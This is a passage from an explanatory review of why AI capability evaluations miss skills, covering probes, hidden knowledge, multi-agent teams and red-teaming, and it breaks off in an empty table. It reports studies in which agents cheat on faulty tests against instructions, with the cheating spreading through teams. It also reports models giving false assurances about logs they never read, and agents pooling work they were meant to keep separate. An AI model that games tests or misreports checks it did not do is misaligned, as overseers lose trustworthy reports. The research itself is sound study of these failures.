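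The probe's high scores also overstate how much logic the small model had done. A probe for the same model still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, because many of the altered conclusions looked implausible by themselves. When the altered sentence used the same words with the roles swapped, a probe scored 0.915 with the premises but only 0.592 without them. So the model did compute something from the premises, but the overall score also reflects how plausible the conclusions looked.

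Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That conclusion is too broad to cover *Inside-Out*. *K* depends only on the order of the answers' scores, so a badly placed threshold, which is equivalent to shifting every score by the same amount, can't lower it. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found must have another cause.

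A better method of scoring the model's outputs might still close the gap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states with outputs in 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the best method that used the probabilities of the answer letters beat the paper's internal measure in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 points. The internal measure usually beat a method that scored the text of each answer instead of its letter.

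All three external scorers in *Inside-Out* judged one answer at a time. Listing the candidates together, labeled with letters, might have revealed more of the models' knowledge, and rerunning the experiment that way would be a good test of its main result. The finding that models never produced some answers would still stand, because someone would have to put those answers on the list.

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. On it, the internal measure scored higher than the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a version of the measure that used only the answers, not the questions, kept 96% of its accuracy, so the measure may mostly have detected which statements looked true.

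Other recent papers also report modest gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output information improved error detection in two models by 0.002 to 0.060 on the same kind of 0.5-to-1 scale. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over predictions from the prompt alone.

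A probe can also predict correctness by detecting which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own hidden states or another model's. The other model's states usually worked about as well. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This weakens many claims that models "know" when they are right. It matters less for *K*, which compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't affect their order.

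A finding from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is harder to dismiss. When a model gives a wrong answer because of a strong association, its internal processing can look nearly identical to correct recall. The hidden states then mainly show that the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. "BMW" for a Volvo B58 looks like an error of this kind. The probe still ranked the correct answers first in that case, but one example isn't enough to show how often it would.

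*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides some evidence that larger models can hold knowledge their answers don't show. In its tests, simple linear models that read language models' hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The result held for models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, estimating a statistic is different from recalling a name, and the linear models had a few dozen labelled examples to learn from.

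### Facts that models store but don't recall

Evaluators usually can't see the hidden states of a company's best models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looks for stored facts using only models' written answers. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text that came just before each one. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given that text, could complete the fact or answer a question about it.

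They then asked four questions without the text. One might ask where Oasis played its first show, and another which band first played at that club. A model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time for the fact to count as known.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that didn't count as stored.

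Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to know only 66%, even if the surrounding text made no difference. Real results for the same fact won't be independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the two percentages still shouldn't be compared directly.

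The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing because both groups face the same tests. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Many models also had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

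The model writes these facts when the prompt resembles the original text, so they aren't hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*. They are closer to the chess skill that GPT-4o showed only when it could repeat the game record. A tester who asked only the bare question would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know them.

### Thinking without useful words

Reasoning helps a model remember where a band first played, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested two explanations. Reasoning might bring up related facts that help the model find the answer, or it might simply give the model more computation before it answers.

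To isolate the second effect, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so turning on reasoning mode didn't explain the whole gain. On the first set, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

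Real reasoning still worked better than filler. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer and put the rest in the prompt. The model then got most of the benefit of reasoning even with reasoning switched off. But reasoning that contained invented facts more often led to a wrong answer.

A model can also do extra computation without writing extra tokens. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can pass its hidden state through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. The user chooses the number of repetitions. More repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests without a written chain of thought.

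For such a model, a token budget doesn't fix the amount of computation. The model might fail one test and pass another that allows the same number of tokens and differs only in the number of internal repetitions. A capability curve would have to include the number of repetitions too.

### Skills that form before prompts reach them

Small experiments let researchers follow a skill as it develops. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. To draw one, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties.

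With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. Park and colleagues also tested the same models by prompting for a stronger blue than they wanted, or by adding the component that stood for blue directly to the activations. Both methods worked in all five runs after about 6,000 steps.

Neither method worked before that point, which is good evidence that the interventions didn't supply the skill. If adding "blue" to the activations were enough to draw the circle, it should have worked on a less-trained model too. The researchers also took the part of the fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. So by then the model could already draw the circle, but it hadn't learned to connect the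 prompt to that skill.

The team found a similar pattern with photographs of faces. One model never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after two million training steps, but it produced them when the researchers changed its activations. These experiments tested simple combinations of two properties, and language models may behave differently.

In another case, memorised answers hide a general method. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learned modular addition. With a modulus of 113, numbers wrap round after 112, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7.

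At first such a network memorises the sums in its training data and fails on new ones. After a long period with little visible progress, its score on new sums rises sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

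for several whole numbers *k*. For 100 + 20, the correct answer, 7, gives the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1. The wrong answer 8 gives 0.998 when *k* = 1, which is almost as high, but −0.61 when *k* = 40. Adding the scores for several values of *k* therefore makes the correct answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues found that this method was growing inside the network well before the score on new sums rose. While it grew, the memorised answers interfered with its output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as noise that badly hampers the general method. The score rose once training had strengthened the method and begun to remove the memorised answers. This is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference.

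A low score partway through training is partly right, because the model's method is incomplete for much of that time. In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the skill appeared suddenly even inside the model.

This approach is also hard to use in practice as an early warning. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers typically analyse the network's finished method first and then look for signs of it in earlier versions. This lets them trace the history of a known skill, but finding one that nobody has described yet is much harder.

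### Chess ideas that people had no words for

An ordinary probe has the same limitation, because people must first label examples of what it should find. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes found many human chess ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. But those probes couldn't identify ideas that people lacked.

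In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for a direction in its hidden states along which each step of the preferred continuation scored higher than the same step of rejected ones. The direction also had to use as few hidden-state values as possible. Each direction they found was a candidate for an idea behind AlphaZero's choice.

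Most candidate ideas were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They kept an idea only if positions that illustrated it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared hidden states from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas because the human games could account for them as well. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

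In one example, White seems ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue with a rook capture. Instead, AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these ideas. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

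| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards | Puzzles per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, by about 22 percentage points on average, but the sample was tiny. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the players might have learned the program's general style instead of particular ideas. The final puzzles may also have been easier. In the version published in 2025, Schut and colleagues write only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

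AlphaZero's skill was visible in its winning play. A test of playing strength would have given it a very high score without revealing which ideas it used. Unlike *Inside-Out*, the study shows that researchers can find useful knowledge inside a model without first knowing what to look for. But their method could find only ideas that another network could learn and that corresponded to a single direction in the hidden states, so it may have filtered out stranger ones.

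### Is knowledge that a model can't use a capability?

One objection to all this work is that a model can contain information without being able to use it. A weather station's records may contain everything needed to predict a storm, but the station can't forecast the weather. If a model never gives the right answer, a critic may say that the probe has the skill and the model only supplies the data.

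This objection is largely right if a capability is defined as the best score under a realistic setup. By that standard, the three models in *Inside-Out* gained 2.5 percentage points from the probe, which is much less impressive than a 40% difference in *K*.

But people may find ways to use the information later, and for some facts they already have. Models that reason before answering recall many facts that they miss when answering directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models also became better at recalling stored knowledge after further training on questions with checkable answers, in which they were rewarded for answering correctly.

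More sampling is less promising for the most deeply hidden facts, since 1,000 attempts didn't produce them once. A tool might help by supplying candidate answers. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers, using the probe to choose raised accuracy to 32.0%. That figure overstates what is possible in practice because the researchers already knew the answers. But a database of every bus manufacturer could supply "Volvo Buses" without anyone knowing that it was correct, and the probe could then choose among the names.

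How realistic such a method is depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can write a prompt can ask for a stronger blue. Moving the threshold between YES and NO requires access to the output probabilities, and using a probe or changing the activations requires access to the model's internals.

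## What can groups of agents do that tests of single agents miss?

Many developers now run several agents on the same task. A group may be able to use knowledge that one model can't use by itself, if another agent asks for it or recognises the right answer. A single agent's low score can therefore miss what several copies of it could do together. But a group uses much more computation than one agent, and its advantage often shrinks or disappears when the single agent gets the same amount.

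### How a group can outdo its members

Agents can search in parallel, each trying a different approach, so that only one has to succeed. They can divide a large job, so that each has less to read and remember. One agent can check another's work, which helps whenever a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. Agents can also keep shared notes, so that what one discovers, the others don't have to rediscover. In summer 2026, agents that were meant to work separately pooled their work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this greatly amplified what they could do.

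A scaffold can get some of these benefits from one model by having it play several roles or make several attempts. The case for a real group is clearest when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a mathematical example that amounts to a game with coins. Three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly.

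Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, discussion can't add information about the answer. Discussion may still help, because models often fail to use all the evidence they have, and talking it over is one way to apply more computation to that evidence.

A single agent that saw all three coins would also answer correctly, so a test of a single agent can often avoid the false negative by giving it all the evidence. That isn't always possible, for example when the material is too long for one context window.

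### Independent attempts and shared mistakes

If agents succeed or fail independently, a large enough group will probably include at least one that solves a task, even if each agent has only a 20% chance. The same is true of repeated independent attempts by one agent. But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for every agent, and each agent solves the other half 40% of the time. Each agent still averages 20%, but adding agents helps much less because the group can never solve more than half the tasks.

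| Agents | At least one succeeds, independent failures | At least one succeeds, half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

In the last column, the correlation between any two agents' results is only 0.25.

When nobody can tell which agent is right, the group may take a vote, and correlation limits votes as well. If *n* agents are each right with probability *p*, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the number of correct votes has variance

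*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives. For independent agents the bracket equals 1. Otherwise the votes are as noisy as those of a smaller independent group with *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) members. At a correlation of 0.25, twenty agents are worth about three and a half independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than four. According to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors are also correlated, and more so for more capable models.

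*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole shortfall, because the vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

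Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can succeed on a question that every member gets wrong. In one comparison of 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on 5.2% of the questions, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted that all of them fail on only about 2%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it represents only 17 problems. The 94.8% limit doesn't apply to a team that builds a new answer out of its members' work.

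### When coordination helps and when it costs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent handed out work and combined the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents talked to one another. Hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates.

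| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
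| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

In the finance tasks, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A lone agent had to do these in sequence and didn't get far with any of them. In one PlanCraft task, by contrast, a lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted a wall. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting was needed. Across all the benchmarks and designs, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the average relative change was −0.3%.

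Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table suggest this is a loose tendency. On Workbench, the single agent scored well above 45%, and decentralised teams still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored below 45%, but teams gained almost nothing. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench scores are also uncertain because each comes from only 20 tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

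The comparison wasn't fully equal in computation either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but they report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the finance gain. It is less likely to explain the PlanCraft loss, since extra tokens would normally help.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, offer an explanation for such mixed results, taken from the study of computers that share work. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to be done in order, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup as

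*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Five agents could finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be split among them, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five identical agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. The one clear advantage of self-organising was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

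These speedups don't show whether a group can solve harder problems, but speed can decide a score when a test has a time limit, as it did for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench. A well-organised group might pass such a test when a single agent would run out of time. However, on jobs that had to be done mostly in order, teams with assigned tasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens to work 1.13 times as fast.

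### Giving one agent the same computation

A common way to report a team's success is to compare it with one quick answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits that difference into two parts:

team − quick answer = (team − best single agent) + (best single agent − quick answer),

where the best single agent has as much computation as the team. Only the first bracket measures the benefit of working together.

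An earlier study tested debate among agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation, so in this study the discussion lowered the group's accuracy.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a quick answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated samples from a single model. The other 70 may not all show a benefit from coordination, because the repeated samples may still have used less computation than the team.

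Even matching the number of agents to the number of samples favours the team, because agents in a debate also have to read one another's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read only the messages from the previous round, the debate costs as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single samples, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. When prompts and answers are equally long, two rounds with five agents cost as much as 20 samples. A fair test of whether a debate helps would therefore give the single model at least 20 attempts. To show that a debate doesn't help, fewer are enough if they already do as well.

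*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference was negligible (42.6% and 42.3%). Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because such a small budget produced no useful reasoning.

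Tran and Kiela argue that theory predicts this. Messages between agents are derived from the evidence, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does, and each summary may lose some. The argument assumes that a single agent can make perfect use of what it reads. A list of axioms contains all the information needed to prove a theorem, but an agent that reads the list still has to find the proof. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked in stages beat the single agent, perhaps because the stages helped filter out the noise.

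These experiments didn't include tools, which may explain why their results differ from the finance results. Agents that search different sources bring in new evidence, whereas Tran and Kiela's agents all worked from the same question. Tests of single agents are therefore most likely to miss capabilities on tasks that need a lot of outside information and can be split into parts. For short questions that fit in one prompt, giving one agent more attempts will usually reveal as much as building a team.

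### Can a team use its best member?

Teams of different models should have an advantage over copies of one model, because each model may know things the others don't. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss each problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. They used 100 problems from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | At least one model correct |
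|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but the "best member" is whichever model did best on each problem. A real team could match that standard only by always knowing whom to trust. The teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 problems, but they were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500.

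The team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers told it which model was the expert on each problem. But they identified the expert from the correct answers, so they supplied part of the solution. Finding the expert without the answers is difficult. Chen tried four programs that picked a model for each question, and the most successful scored only half a percentage point higher than always using the best model.

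Teams can also fail to use an expert's knowledge even when they know who the expert is. In another task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's explanations of how useful each item was. Even when the others knew who this agent was, the team's ranking error was 82% larger than the expert's. The other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and theirs, and larger teams did worse. The agents used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Because the teams compromised, a single agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

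A team's score is therefore also a lower bound on what its models can do together. The models may have the right answer among them but be led away from it by discussion, and organising the same models differently might let them reach it.

### Testing one model as a teammate

You can't tell from a team's score which member caused a failure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the rest of the team fixed and changes only the model being tested. Its benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, handling conflict and checking inherited work. The model does each task alone with all the facts, then with a cooperative teammate, and then with a teammate scripted to cause a problem. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score.

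All 19 models scored 20.2 to 46.6 points lower when the teammate caused a problem than in the cooperative version. General capability predicted much of the result, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points.

Agents sometimes failed because they didn't notice what the team needed. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, the day an absent colleague planned to place a large order. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In a task about scheduling surgery, Opus noticed the problem on a colleague's list and Astra didn't. Both models could do both tasks alone, so single-agent tests would have rated them equal on each.

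In other cases the models noticed the problem but gave in. The five leading models always found the best division of supplies when they worked alone, and they found it 84% of the time with a cooperative teammate. With a teammate who threatened to walk away, they met all the criteria for success only 14% of the time. But the scoring rewards firmness. The deals they accepted still had 95% of the maximum joint value, and many people would accept a slightly worse deal to keep a colleague.

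A more serious weakness appeared in larger groups. Wu and colleagues asked models to review their teammates' test logs, one of which had been altered to hide a forbidden change. With up to four teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false assurance about logs they hadn't read. With sixteen, they did so in 74% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol read every log. The Claude models reported the problem whenever they opened the altered log, so they failed mainly because they didn't check every log.

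Most of these errors are the opposite of false negatives, because the solo test makes the model look better than it is in a team. But they also matter for false negatives. If a team fails because one member gives in or misses a colleague's need, it might succeed with a different model of similar solo ability in that role.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

A group can also change what its members tend to do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

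Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

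Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheats when honest agents posted warnings, and 30% were when they did not.

Some agents cheated without an example, so the record mostly changed agents' tendency to cheat rather than their ability. It may also have helped a little with the method. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

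Part of the effect does not depend on being in a group. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

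Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use. Evaluators could adapt the method to tests of single agents with little extra work, by giving one agent a prepared record of other agents' work, with and without an accepted cheat, and comparing what it does. This test would miss behaviour that develops only over several rounds of live interaction, but it would have detected the largest effect Vaid found.

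## How well do red-teaming and open-ended probing by people find missed capabilities?

Vaid already had reason to suspect cheating might spread, and so planted cheats in the record. Nobody can design a test that way for a skill they haven't thought of, so developers also ask people to explore a model by hand.

Red-teamers search for harmful or unwanted behaviour, usually of a kind they can name in advance. In open-ended probing, people use a model without a fixed list of tasks and follow up whatever surprises them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly distinguishes "red teaming", which stress-tests particular safeguards, from "probing", in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. The two often overlap. In 2024, for example, OpenAI asked GPT-4o's red-teamers both to stress-test safeguards and to do "exploratory capability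 discovery".

### Testing before a release

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on how it tested the model, describes a red-teaming exercise on biological risk. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, examined whether the model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. They used an earlier version of the model that had search and research tools and didn't refuse harmful requests. Each expert rated the model's help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. They also scored the model on eight abilities in which weakness had limited earlier models.

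The median rating for help was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have treated a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of the more dangerous of two capability levels. This rule prevents one easily impressed expert from deciding the result, but a skill that shows only in one expert's narrow speciality would not meet it.

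The same system card includes impressions from staff who used the model in their ordinary work, which is closer to open-ended probing. Some engineers found the model slow and got less out of it when they worked with it interactively, and it showed its coding ability better when they left it to work alone for a long time. Anthropic presents these impressions as illustrations, not as evidence for or against its formal results, but they suggest that a tester who only worked with the model step by step could have underrated it.

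OpenAI also collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 partners with early access, alongside targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That many partners will probably try more kinds of task than a dozen experts would, but they are mostly trying to get their own work done and may not report an odd skill that is no use to them.

Instructions can narrow even a very open exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late-2024 event open to any resident of the organising institution's jurisdiction. Participants tried to produce as many rule violations as possible in three set situations, one of which was getting a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. A participant who noticed that the guide was unexpectedly good at something else had no reason to report it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises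 this kind of point-scoring and argues that teams should ask what they did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use, which is a broader question but still one about failures.

Outside testers often have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to compile a list of actual testing periods from public documents, then spot-checked it. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

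Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less of access usually can't design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or repeat tests that went wrong, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Their argument is plausible, though it is based on how evaluators work and not on an experiment that gave teams different amounts of time. However, longer access can delay a release, and the model may change during testing.

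METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and could read the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI had no access before the release, although it had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5.

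### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a skill shows in a fraction *p* of the probes that people might try, and they choose their probes independently. The chance that at least one of *n* probes finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a skill appears in one probe in 1,000, the chance of finding it with 1,000 probes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 3,000 probes, the chance rises to about 95%. If 3,000 independent probes find nothing, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the skill appears in fewer than about one in 1,000 probes of the same kind.

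"Of the same kind" is an important condition. In an invented example, people probe a model in 20 formats, and the skill shows in 2% of probes in one format and never in the other 19. The average across all the formats is still one in 1,000. One team picks a format at random and uses it for every probe, while another divides its probes equally among the 20.

| Number of probes | Chance of finding the skill, one format | Chance of finding the skill, 20 formats |
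|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 64% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 95% |

The first team almost always fails because it has probably picked a format in which the skill never shows, so even a million probes wouldn't help. The second team does better with 200 probes than the first does with 3,000. Real testers may do worse than the first team because they tend to choose a familiar format, and somebody has probably already found the skills that show there. Spreading the probes works only if the right format is among the 20.

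The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that probes are independent and that testers always notice the skill when it appears. Probes by the same person are seldom independent, because people return to their favourite ideas. If testers recognise the skill only one time in ten, the chance that 3,000 probes find it falls from 95% to 26%. Testers could easily miss a skill that nobody expects, since an unusual answer may look like a mistake.

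Developers use the same reasoning when they test safeguards. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model that faces *n* attacks passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI also says of its alignment tests that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Automation allows far more attacks when the target is known. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for one type of gap in its safeguards. That search provides little evidence about skills it wasn't looking for.

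### Opening the search to outsiders

One way to get more variety is to invite outsiders. Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, tried this in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They organised AI entries in two "capture the flag" hacking contests, in which teams exploit weaknesses in a system to find hidden text. Outsiders could enter any AI agent, and the agents competed against human teams on the same problems.

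The first contest, in March 2025, had 20 problems, a 48-hour limit and a prize pool of $7,500. Teams could run all the problems on their own computers. Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that their own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. The second contest, a week later, had 62 problems, which were more varied, and about two thirds of them required the agent to interact with another machine. The table shows four of the agents.

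| Agent | Work on its design | Solved in first contest (of 20) | Solved in second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
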